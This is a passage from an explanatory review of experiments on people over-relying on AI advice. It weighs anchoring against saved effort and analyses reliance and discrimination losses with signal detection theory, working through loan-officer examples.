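Anchoring predicts this result, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points for the effect of 15 extra seconds. Saved effort also explains the result. Nobody could move on to the next student until the time ran out, so people had nothing else to do and lost nothing by thinking for longer. And someone who has only 10 seconds may not get through all ten facts, in which case it is sensible to rely on an AI that is supposedly right 85% of the time.

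The second experiment had 479 participants and used an AI that had only seven of the ten facts. Some people worked without the AI. In two of the groups that had it, people got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. One of these two groups was also shown whether the confidence was low or high. The table shows how often people were right when the AI's confidence was low and its answer was wrong.

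| Group | Time for these cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time for every case | 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it is unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when it is unsure, confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. Giving people extra time and showing them the AI's confidence raised accuracy by about 7.5 points compared with equal or random time, but no group saw the confidence without the extra time, so Rastogi and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. A threshold rule would predict that the confidence label works by itself, since people can see from it that q is low.

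People who saw the AI's answer did about 24 points worse on these cases than people who had no AI, when both had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues treat this as evidence of anchoring. But anyone who gives an AI any weight will do worse on the cases it gets wrong, and the participants had a good reason to give it weight. People without the AI were right about 62% of the time overall. If someone that accurate believed the AI was right 85% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would expect it to be right in about 78% of their disagreements. The AI was actually right only 60% of the time, so people were acting on a false belief that the researchers had given them.

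One result goes against anchoring, which should make people agree with the AI more when they have less time. When the AI was sure, people who had only 10 seconds agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups that had about 18 seconds on average. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the people with 10 seconds had come to distrust the AI, perhaps because they got more time only when it was unsure.

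### Judging before or after the algorithm

Evidence about time leaves the question open, so experiments that vary whether people see the advice before or after answering are more informative. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to predict whether real offenders from Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. For each offender, workers estimated the probability of rearrest and then gave a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw an algorithm's risk estimate alongside the description of the offender. The other group answered first, then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their answers.

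People who answered before seeing the algorithm's prediction ended up significantly closer to it than people who saw it first. If people anchored on the algorithm, the opposite should have happened. The two groups' predictions were about equally accurate.

Anchoring doesn't easily explain this result, whether on the algorithm's estimate or on one's own, because people who answer first could also anchor on their own answer and should then move too little. Being asked for a second estimate right after seeing the algorithm's may have felt like an invitation to change the first. Workers also spent a median of only 10 seconds per offender, so those who saw everything at once may have paid little attention to the algorithm.

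Other evidence on order is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who answered before seeing the AI's advice made more accurate predictions. In the image-classification experiments described earlier, accuracy was similar in both orders. Any effect of order seems to be small or to depend on the task.

An experiment that records only adoption could also miss anchoring. The workers in Fogliato's study moved their probability estimates substantially towards the algorithm's but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions of rearrest. They often said "yes" at probabilities well below 50%. Someone who says "yes" at anything above 35% can move from 60% to 45% and still say "yes", so a count of adopted answers would not record the 15-point change.

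### Making checking easier or more rewarding

The best evidence for the saved-effort explanation comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right about 84% of the time, so participants had no strong reason to defer to the AI or to ignore it.

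Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line. In a large maze, this is much less work than searching for the way out. Other participants got the path in words ("left, up, right"), which takes far longer to follow.

Most of the results are on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points. A positive number in the table means fewer wrong acceptances, and the effect is clear if its interval excludes zero.

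| Change | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze instead of medium, no explanation | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Highlighted path added, small maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path added, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path added, large maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of words, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path instead of words, large maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
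| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, large maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

This pattern fits the formula well. An explanation helps when it saves a lot of work. It does little for a small maze, which people can solve at a glance, or when reading the explanation is as tiring as solving the maze. Earlier studies found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

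In the bonus experiment, 114 participants each solved some mazes for 1 cent and others for 50 cents. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always finds the right exit, checking gains an average of 0.2 cents at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants earn those amounts in 0.6 seconds and 30 seconds. Nobody can check a large maze in 0.6 seconds, so a person who cared only about money should have accepted every suggestion at the low bonus. Money also made people overrule a wrong AI more often in the film-trivia experiments of Marcoccia and colleagues.

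The results for maze size are harder to interpret because large mazes take more effort, but people also get them wrong more often. The researchers ensured this by discarding small mazes that anyone in a six-person pretest got wrong and larger ones that everyone got right. In the threshold rule of Bansal and colleagues, q ≥ a − λ/(1 + β), a harder task lowers the cutoff both by raising λ and by lowering the person's accuracy, a. Some of the people who accepted wrong suggestions in the harder mazes may have searched hard and failed.

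In one exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this explanation accepted a wrong suggestion, but the sample was small, with about 45 wrong suggestions in total. The blue line also did more than save effort, since anyone who noticed it could see that the AI had made a mistake. Still, people who are certain that an answer is wrong don't seem to stay anchored to it.

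Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to measure how much people value explanations. They let 76 people choose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation too for fewer credits. They adjusted the second amount after each choice to estimate when people would be indifferent between the two. In medium mazes, people would give up about 19 more credits (just under 2 cents) for a highlighted path than for a written one. But participants earned credits only for correct answers, so part of that difference may be the value of being right more often. The study also didn't test whether the people who valued explanations most were the ones who over-relied on the AI without them.

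### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before following an AI. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had to click a button to see them, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while seeing a message that the AI was processing the image.

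The three designs had similar effects, so the researchers pooled them. These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first cut their acceptance of wrong AI answers by 16 points but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so people who had to think first must have done slightly worse on the questions it got right. A rough calculation from the averages puts their accuracy on those questions at about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the AI's answer immediately.

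Anchoring easily explains why people accept wrong AI answers less often in these conditions. People who have to answer first, or who spend 30 seconds looking at the meal, form their own idea before the AI's answer can influence them.

But saved effort explains it just as well. Someone who has to answer first has already done the work, so accepting the AI's answer no longer saves any. Suppose the loan officer is right 75% of the time alone, with λ at 0.1 and β at 1. If she hasn't opened the file, she accepts the AI's advice at 70% confidence or higher. Once she has worked through the file, her cutoff is 75%. If the AI's confidence is 72%, she accepts its answer in the first case and keeps her own in the second, without any anchoring. The 30-second wait works in a similar way, because people have nothing else to do and so give up nothing by thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the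 experiment as a change in the effort of relying on the AI.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the order while keeping the amount of thinking the same. The designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested changed both.

Their data on personality fit the effort explanation less well. They asked participants how much they enjoyed thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition. People who enjoy it should have a lower λ and check more. But when the AI's answer appeared immediately, the half who enjoyed thinking most followed its wrong suggestions 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other half. Both halves found the right ingredient in fewer than 10% of these cases, so the second half weren't catching more errors. They more often made a different mistake of their own. Some of them may have been paying less attention to both the AI and the meal.

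### When people reject advice that is right

Saved effort can explain why people accept too much advice, but it doesn't easily explain why people who have already answered reject good advice, because accepting it at that point takes no work. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found many such rejections in an experiment reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their own. The AI was a script that answered ten of the puzzles correctly.

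In eight puzzles, the AI was either right and sure or wrong and unsure, so its confidence matched its answer. In seven, it was right and unsure or wrong and sure, and in the other five it reported medium confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its answer and by only 2 when it didn't.

The researchers used two measures of bias. Conservatism bias looks at people who started with a wrong answer. It is the ratio of how often they rejected correct advice to how often they took it, so a value above 1 means they rejected it more often. Automation bias looks at people who started with the right answer, and compares how often they switched to a wrong one with how often they kept their own.

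| AI's confidence | Conservatism bias | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 1.44 | 0.07 |
| Low | 5.96 | 0.14 |
| Matching the answer | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Wrong way round | 6.29 | 0.46 |

Low AI confidence led people to reject correct advice they needed. More people gave up their own correct answers when the AI's confidence was high, though even then they kept their answers more often than not.

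A person who followed a simple cutoff on the AI's stated confidence, with no idea how reliable it was, would produce the same pattern as the one in the table. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may instead have sensed when the AI's confidence didn't match its accuracy, and become more stubborn as a result. But the mismatch can't be separated from the stated confidence here. When the AI is right, low confidence is the mismatch, so the 5.96 and the 6.29 describe essentially the same decisions. When it is wrong, high confidence is the mismatch, which is why 0.46 appears twice.

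A cutoff doesn't explain why people were so reluctant to change their answers at medium confidence. In a pilot study, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, only the AI would be right in about 37% of cases, and only the person in 13%. People would therefore have done better to take the AI's answer in most disagreements. Anchoring on their own first answer could explain why they didn't, as could overconfidence or not knowing how good the AI was, since nobody told them.

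Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same confidence labels. If the puzzles with low-confidence advice happened to have right answers that looked implausible, people would have rejected the advice more often whatever the label.

A script that displays a label is very different from a chatbot that argues for its answer. The experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, in which a chatbot argued for wrong answers, is closer to how people now use AI. But everyone talked to the chatbot before giving a final answer, and the experiment wasn't designed to vary the order or the effort of checking, so we can't tell from it whether people were anchored or saving effort.

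### Both explanations in one model

People could also save effort on some cases and be anchored on others. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) presents a simulation that allows for this. Its main example is a doctor who reads scans for cancer with help from an AI. In one version, the doctor accepts the AI's reading without review if the AI's confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise, she also reads the scan herself and takes a weighted average of the two readings. Both count equally if she judges the scan first, but if she sees the AI's reading first, an "anchor weight" pulls the average towards it.

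To apply this to the loan officer, we take her threshold from the effort rule. Suppose the AI estimates a 72% chance that she should refuse a loan. If she opened the file, her own estimate would be only 25%.

| Effort cost λ | Her cutoff | What she does | Combined belief in refusal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70% | Accepts the AI's answer unread | – | Refuse |
| 0.05 | 72.5% | Reads the file, AI's answer has 70% of the weight | 58% | Refuse |
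| 0.05 | 72.5% | Reads the file, both have equal weight | 48.5% | Grant |

Making the file easier to read gets her to open it, but she still refuses if the AI's answer has anchored her. Showing her the AI's answer later would fix the anchoring, but only if she reads the file. Researchers who test only one of these remedies might conclude that it doesn't work, even though both problems are real.

The simulation also includes costs to the hospital rather than the patient, such as a lawsuit over a cancer that the doctor would have caught without the AI. With these costs included, having the doctor judge first and consult the AI only when unsure was one of the arrangements that did well for both patients and the hospital. This avoids anchoring on the AI but gives up most of the saved effort. Lehner and Yeo point out that it increases the doctor's workload, which their reported results leave out.

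The simulation uses no data from real people, and its thresholds are set by hand instead of derived from effort. None of the reported runs changes only the anchor weight, so we can't tell how much that weight matters even within the model. The simulation does show that anchoring and saved effort are compatible explanations, which is useful because most experiments treat them as rivals.

### Which predictions researchers have tested

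| Prediction | Explanation | Direct test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier checking reduces wrong acceptances | Effort | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Supported |
| Higher pay for right answers reduces them | Effort | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Supported |
| More time with the AI's answer in view reduces them | Both | Rastogi and colleagues | Supported in the first experiment, not in the second |
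| People end up closer to the AI if they see its answer first | Anchoring | Fogliato and colleagues | The opposite happened |
| Order makes no difference once people have done the same work | Effort | None of these experiments | Unknown |

On this evidence, saved effort explains over-reliance better than anchoring does. But most of the support comes from one team's set of maze studies, in which people could check an answer with near certainty. A loan officer can't check a file and be that sure whether the applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to such uncertain decisions.

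They also changed the reward for a right answer but not the penalty for a wrong one. The effort rule gives the same weight to a point gained and a point lost, so it predicts that changing the reward or the penalty would work equally well. If people mind losses more than they value gains, a penalty should work better.

Testing the last prediction in the table requires an experiment in which everyone spends 30 seconds on each case and then gives a single answer. Half would see the AI's suggestion from the start, and half only at the end. If both groups put in the same effort and the first group still accepted more wrong suggestions, saved effort couldn't explain the difference. Recording what people looked at would show whether they had done the same work, or whether those who saw the suggestion early had stopped reading.

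## Is the threshold misplaced, or can people not tell good advice from bad?

Most of the experiments on anchoring and saved effort counted how often people accepted an AI's wrong answers. A loan officer may accept many wrong answers because her cutoff is too low, so she accepts too much advice of every kind. Or she may accept about the right amount of advice but be unable to tell which recommendations are wrong. In that case, raising her cutoff would make her reject more good advice along with the bad.

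### Bad luck and bad judgment

Suppose two people with identical circumstances apply for a loan, and an AI predicts that both will repay. A loan officer follows its advice and grants both loans. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion, the officer over-relied on the AI for the second loan but not the first, although she had no way to tell the two cases apart.

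*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses an example like this to criticize what it calls outcome-graded reliance. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person could know at the time.

Outcome grading can also miss large differences in performance. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, doing an image task with 1,000 possible answers. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see immediately when it is right. Both accept its correct answers and otherwise rely on themselves, so their reliance is nearly perfect when graded by outcome. Yet Avery ends up right 82% of the time and Blake 55%.

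Guo and colleagues add that a simple count weights all mistakes equally. If the AI has a 51% chance of being right and the officer 49%, it hardly matters whose answer she picks, but it matters a great deal if the chances are 95% and 5%. They therefore measure reliance by how much it lowers the person's payoff.

Researchers still grade reliance by its outcome. For example, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance whenever someone switches from a right answer to follow wrong AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of recent literature, found three common ways of defining reliance and clear gaps in how researchers measure it.

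The count of wrong acceptances is still useful for comparing groups. If researchers randomly assign people to two groups that judge the same cases with the same AI, luck should affect both groups about equally, so a large gap in wrong acceptances is unlikely to be luck. The maze studies are therefore still good evidence that easier checking reduces wrong acceptances. But researchers can't tell from the count whether either group followed the AI more than it should have.

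### Two sources of loss

To answer that question, Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the person's unaided answer and the AI's answer, and chooses one of them. The rational baseline is this decision-maker's score when they must always follow the same party, so it equals the higher of the AI's score and the person's unaided score. The rational benchmark is their score when they can choose case by case, using the correct probabilities. The benchmark can't be lower than the baseline because a decision-maker can always ignore extra information, as Amin and colleagues point out in their Bayesian model.

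Suppose the officer decides 600 loan files alone, then sees the AI's recommendations and decides again. She and the AI agree on 300 files and are right about 270 of them. They disagree on 150 files from self-employed applicants, where the AI is right 80% of the time, and on 150 from salaried applicants, where she is right 80% of the time.

The officer and the AI each get 420 files right alone, so the baseline is 0.70. A rational decision-maker would follow the AI on the disputed self-employed files and the officer on the disputed salaried ones. This would get 510 files right, for a benchmark of 0.85 with a reliance level of 50%.

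The officer follows the AI on 180 of the 300 disagreements, a reliance level of 60%, so she over-relies. To find how much this lowers her score, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly that often. Such a person would follow it on all 150 disputed self-employed files and only 30 of the salaried ones, and would get 492 files right. The officer follows it on 110 self-employed files and 70 salaried ones, and gets 444 right.

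| | Files right, out of 600 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 420 | 0.70 |
| The officer with the AI | 444 | 0.74 |
| Best possible at her reliance level | 492 | 0.82 |
| Rational benchmark | 510 | 0.85 |

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, here 0.85 − 0.82 = 0.03. Discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases, here 0.82 − 0.74 = 0.08. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is the most that combining the two opinions could add. The gap here is 0.15, so the officer loses 20% of the possible gain through her reliance level and 53% through poor discrimination, and achieves the remaining 27%.

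Grading the officer by outcomes would instead suggest that she mainly needs to follow the AI less, because she accepts 78 wrong recommendations and rejects 48 right ones. But even the rational decision-maker would accept 30 wrong recommendations and reject 30 right ones.

The split doesn't explain why an officer has trouble telling good recommendations from bad ones. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, she could be misjudging the AI's chance of being right or her own. She could also be skimming her files to save effort. That would make it harder to tell which recommendations are wrong, and the lost accuracy would count as discrimination loss even if she values the time she saves more.

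### Three experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one from 2019, Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which later used the same data, reports that people were right only 51% of the time without the AI, while the AI was right 87% of the time. In every condition, people who saw the AI's prediction did worse than the AI alone, and so did a rational decision-maker who followed the AI only as often as they did. People relied on the AI so little that they could not have matched it even if they had told its good advice from its bad perfectly.

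Combining the two opinions also offered little gain. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would be right about 94% of the time, only seven percentage points more than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

They also found that discrimination loss was smaller when people saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw a heatmap explaining its prediction. Reliance loss was similar in both cases. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI would do better than they would. But the figure was the same for every review, so it is unclear how it could have helped people tell which predictions to doubt.

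Gagan Bansal, who derived the expected-utility cutoff, was also first author of *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), which reports an experiment closer to the loan officer example. People answered multiple-choice questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either could alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve scores further, because the explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The paper suggested that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI.

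Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their scores very little. People who followed the AI just as often, but on the right questions, could have scored close to the benchmark. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and people achieved only a small part of the gain available from combining their answers with the AI's. An explanation that made everyone more cautious would therefore have helped little, because people needed help telling which answers were wrong.

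The third experiment was the 2021 rearrest study by Fogliato and colleagues, in which accuracy was similar whether people answered before seeing the algorithm's prediction or saw it from the start. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Their final answers were also closer to the algorithm's, so they may have done better on reliance simply by following it more.

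Guo and colleagues also conclude that people were better at estimating the probability of rearrest than at predicting it with a yes or no, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The probability score is 1 minus the squared error, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75, while someone who tosses a coin for each yes-or-no prediction scores 0.5 on average. Better evidence for their conclusion is that advice raised people's probability scores but did little for their yes-or-no predictions.

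### A benchmark with too much hindsight

To calculate a benchmark, researchers need the probability that each party is right on each case, and they usually have to estimate it from the experiment itself. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the observed results as the true probabilities. If every case is unique, like a hotel review, each has only one observed result, so the "rational" decision-maker in effect knows the right answer in advance.

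This brings back some of the problem with outcome grading. In the loan example, a decision-maker with hindsight would settle every disagreement correctly and get 570 of the 600 files right, raising the benchmark from 0.85 to 0.95. The best possible score at the officer's reliance level would rise from 0.82 to 0.90, and her discrimination loss would double from 0.08 to 0.16. The additional 0.08 is bad luck, since she could not have known from the files which of the AI's 80% recommendations would turn out wrong.

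Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this method overstates the benchmark. They therefore repeated the analysis with a lower estimate, made by grouping similar cases and testing the result on data not used to form the groups. Discrimination loss was still the main problem in the law school test, so that finding doesn't depend on hindsight. They report that their other conclusions held too. However, as they describe the rearrest results in the second analysis, people who saw the prediction from the start appear to have had the lower reliance loss, which is the opposite of the main analysis. The effect of answering first is therefore uncertain.

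### Is the benchmark fair to people who know less?

Even without hindsight, the benchmark assumes that the decision-maker knows how often each party is right on each kind of case, and few participants do. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if they gave participants enough information for a rational person to find the best choice.

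One review examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of these, people faced uncertain cases with a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. At least 14 paid everyone a flat fee, so the payment gave participants no reason to avoid one kind of mistake more than another.

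Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. The participants know that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they see its confidence in each prediction. But they don't know how common delays are, or whether the confidence figure accounts for which outcome the AI has predicted. If the AI is more reliable when it predicts "on time" than when it predicts "delayed", they can't work out how much to trust a particular prediction. If participants who also see explanations follow more wrong predictions, the experimenters might report that explanations cause over-reliance, even though the participants couldn't have known how much to rely on the AI.

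The same objection applies to the loan officer. Suppose she knows only that she and the AI are each right 70% of the time. Those figures give her no reason to favour either side when they disagree, so a rational person with no other information would expect to score 0.70 whatever they did. The officer scored 0.74. To reach 0.85, she would have to know that the AI does better on disputed self-employed files and she does better on disputed salaried ones, so it would be odd to call her irrational for falling short.

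People often learn from experience when to override an automatic system. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers, who usually leave a camera's exposure on automatic but override it for snowy landscapes. An officer could learn in the same way, but even a perfectly rational learner would make mistakes while learning.

Hullman and colleagues defend the rational benchmark against the common complaint that nobody is perfectly rational. They argue that it gives researchers a well-understood standard from which to measure departures, without assuming that people meet it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) treats the benchmark as an upper limit on what any team of people and AI can achieve, which helps researchers find information that the team hasn't used.

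A benchmark based on full knowledge seems best used to estimate how much a bank might gain by training its officers or redesigning the screen. But to judge whether an officer is rational, we need to compare her with a rational person who has only the information she has. A large discrimination loss can come from a lack of information as easily as from bias.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish four ways that people who understand the task can still fall short of the benchmark. The officer might start with the wrong idea of how often applicants default, misread the AI's score, combine it badly with what she already believes, or choose the worse action given her final belief. Only the last would be a badly placed cutoff in the strict sense. To tell these errors apart, researchers need to ask about beliefs as well as decisions, as they did with the radiologists and fact-checkers.

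### Ten datasets and a reluctance to switch

Berger and colleagues examined both reliance and discrimination in much more data. They combined ten datasets from experiments published between 2019 and 2024, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Doctors judged skin lesions and growths found during colonoscopies. Other participants judged news headlines, possible deepfake videos, and reviews of books, beer and hotels, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested.

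People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues describe these choices with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Each piece of advice gives a person some impression of how good it is. Correct advice seems better on average, but some wrong advice seems better than some correct advice. The person accepts advice when their impression of it is above some cutoff, so this is another threshold rule.

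The theory uses two numbers. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means a general tendency to reject advice, and a negative c means a tendency to accept it. The formulas are

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

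c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at 0. Here, z(34%) is −0.41 and z(20%) is −0.84, so

d′ = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = −½ × (−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63.

A d′ of 0.43 is low. Someone with this ability and no response bias would accept 58% of right advice and 42% of wrong advice. People also strongly tended to reject the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong (c = 0.63).

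### Where the cutoff should have been

The best cutoff depends on how often the AI is right when people disagree with it. In the pooled data, people disagreed with a correct AI in 21% of all cases and with an incorrect AI in 13%, so the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements (21/34).

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for the best cutoff, in the context of people checking AI-assisted work. Applied to advice, it tells a person to accept when their impression is at least L times as likely to come from right advice as from wrong advice, where

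L = (chance the advice is wrong / chance it is right) × (cost of wrongly accepting / cost of wrongly rejecting).

In the signal detection model, an impression x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from right advice as from wrong advice. The best cutoff is therefore

c = ln(L) / d′.

If both mistakes are equally bad, L is 13/21, or 0.62, and the best c is −0.48/0.43 = −1.12. A person with this cutoff would accept nearly everything. The table shows what different combinations of discrimination and bias would produce. It is only an illustration, because it treats the ten datasets as a single task with two possible answers.

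| Policy in disagreements | d′ | c | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | 0.43 | 0.63 | 34% | 20% | 52% |
| Always follow the AI | – | – | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Best cutoff, same discrimination | 0.43 | −1.12 | 91% | 82% | 63% |
| Better discrimination, same cutoff | 1.13 | 0.63 | 48% | 12% | 63% |
| Better discrimination and best cutoff | 1.13 | −0.42 | 84% | 44% | 73% |

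Moving the cutoff would raise accuracy in disagreements by about 11 percentage points. To gain as much without moving it, people would need a d′ of about 1.13, more than twice their actual d′. But with discrimination this poor, the best cutoff is only about one percentage point more accurate than always following the AI. To improve much beyond that, people would need to recognize wrong advice more reliably.

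We can also split the loss in these figures into reliance loss and discrimination loss, using a benchmark that has hindsight and so is always right. People followed the AI in about 29% of disagreements. At that rate, they could have been right at most 67% of the time, but they were right 52% of the time. The reliance loss is therefore 33 points (100 minus 67) and the discrimination loss is 15 (67 minus 52). In the law school test, by contrast, people followed the AI at close to the best rate, and nearly all the loss came from discrimination.

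### Could such a high cutoff be rational?

The pooled result could reflect people's beliefs or payoffs rather than bias against AI advice, even though the image-classification workers described earlier came close to the best policy. When discrimination is poor, small changes in beliefs or payoffs move the best cutoff a long way, because the formula divides by d′. A c of 0.63 would be the best choice for someone who considered wrongly accepting advice about 2.1 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, as a worker might well do if visible reliance on AI hurt their reputation.

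Wrong beliefs about the AI's accuracy could have the same effect. If wrongly accepting advice were as bad as wrongly rejecting it, 0.63 would also be the best cutoff for someone who thought the AI was right in 43% of disagreements, when it was actually right in 62%. As with the freelancers, acceptance rates alone can't show whether reputation or wrong beliefs explain the cutoff, but they do show that people would have made more correct decisions by accepting more advice.

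The acceptance rates are also uncertain. In six of the ten datasets, the same people answered with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could see who switched. In the other four, they had to infer switching by comparing people who had advice with people who didn't. Berger and colleagues set the acceptance rate for a case to zero if everyone without advice already agreed with the AI, although there was no disagreement to settle. This may make people look more stubborn than they were.

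The data on news headlines have a different problem. The AI, an early version of ChatGPT, was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who then kept their own correct answer counted as rejecting wrong advice, even though the AI had given them no clear advice.

The right remedy also varies between tasks. On the hotel reviews, people could have gained a lot just by following the much more accurate AI more often. On the book reviews, people working alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's response bias was already close to neutral. Always following the AI would have made their decisions worse, so they needed better discrimination.

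### A second person instead of advice

Berger and colleagues propose a way to combine human and AI decisions without anyone having to judge advice. A person and the AI each decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides the case without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers tested this by pairing people's existing unaided answers in every possible combination, so no such teams worked together.

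The method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people given AI advice adopted it 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people given AI advice rejected it 80% of the time.

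Berger and colleagues attribute the poor performance of advice both to weak discrimination and to people taking too little advice. Their abstract mentions only weak discrimination, but the pooled figures suggest that taking too little advice matters more here. If we treat the second person's choices as accepting or rejecting the AI's answer, the second person has a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. The second person was hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people with advice, whose d′ was 0.43, but sided with the AI far more often. On the pooled figures, the second person would be right in about 62% of disagreements, the same as always following the AI. People with advice would reach 61% if they kept their own d′ but adopted the second person's c.

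The comparison between 34% and 71% is not a direct measure of stubbornness, however. The person who saw the advice had already looked at the case and got it wrong, often because something about it was misleading. The second person is newly picked from the whole group, many of whom would get the case right. Even a perfectly rational person would give some weight to the evidence that had misled them, and so would adopt the right answer less often than someone starting afresh.

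Berger and colleagues also report that their signal detection model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is weaker support for the model than it sounds, because they estimated acceptance rates from the same decisions whose accuracy they then predicted. The test mostly shows that their simplifying assumptions, such as that mistakes are unrelated, did little harm. It doesn't show that people compare an impression with a cutoff.

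The method takes more labor, since 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person. In five studies that allowed a comparison by skill, the method beat AI advice by 8 points when the first person was among the weakest third, but by only 1.9 points when they were among the strongest third. When the second person was among the weakest third, the team did slightly worse than the first person would have done with AI advice.

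Four datasets also included conditions in which the AI explained its answers, 16 in all. The tie-breaking method was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three were from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second opinion was little better than chance. In that dataset, people who saw the AI's prediction together with its accuracy were 6 percentage points more accurate than the tie-breaking method.
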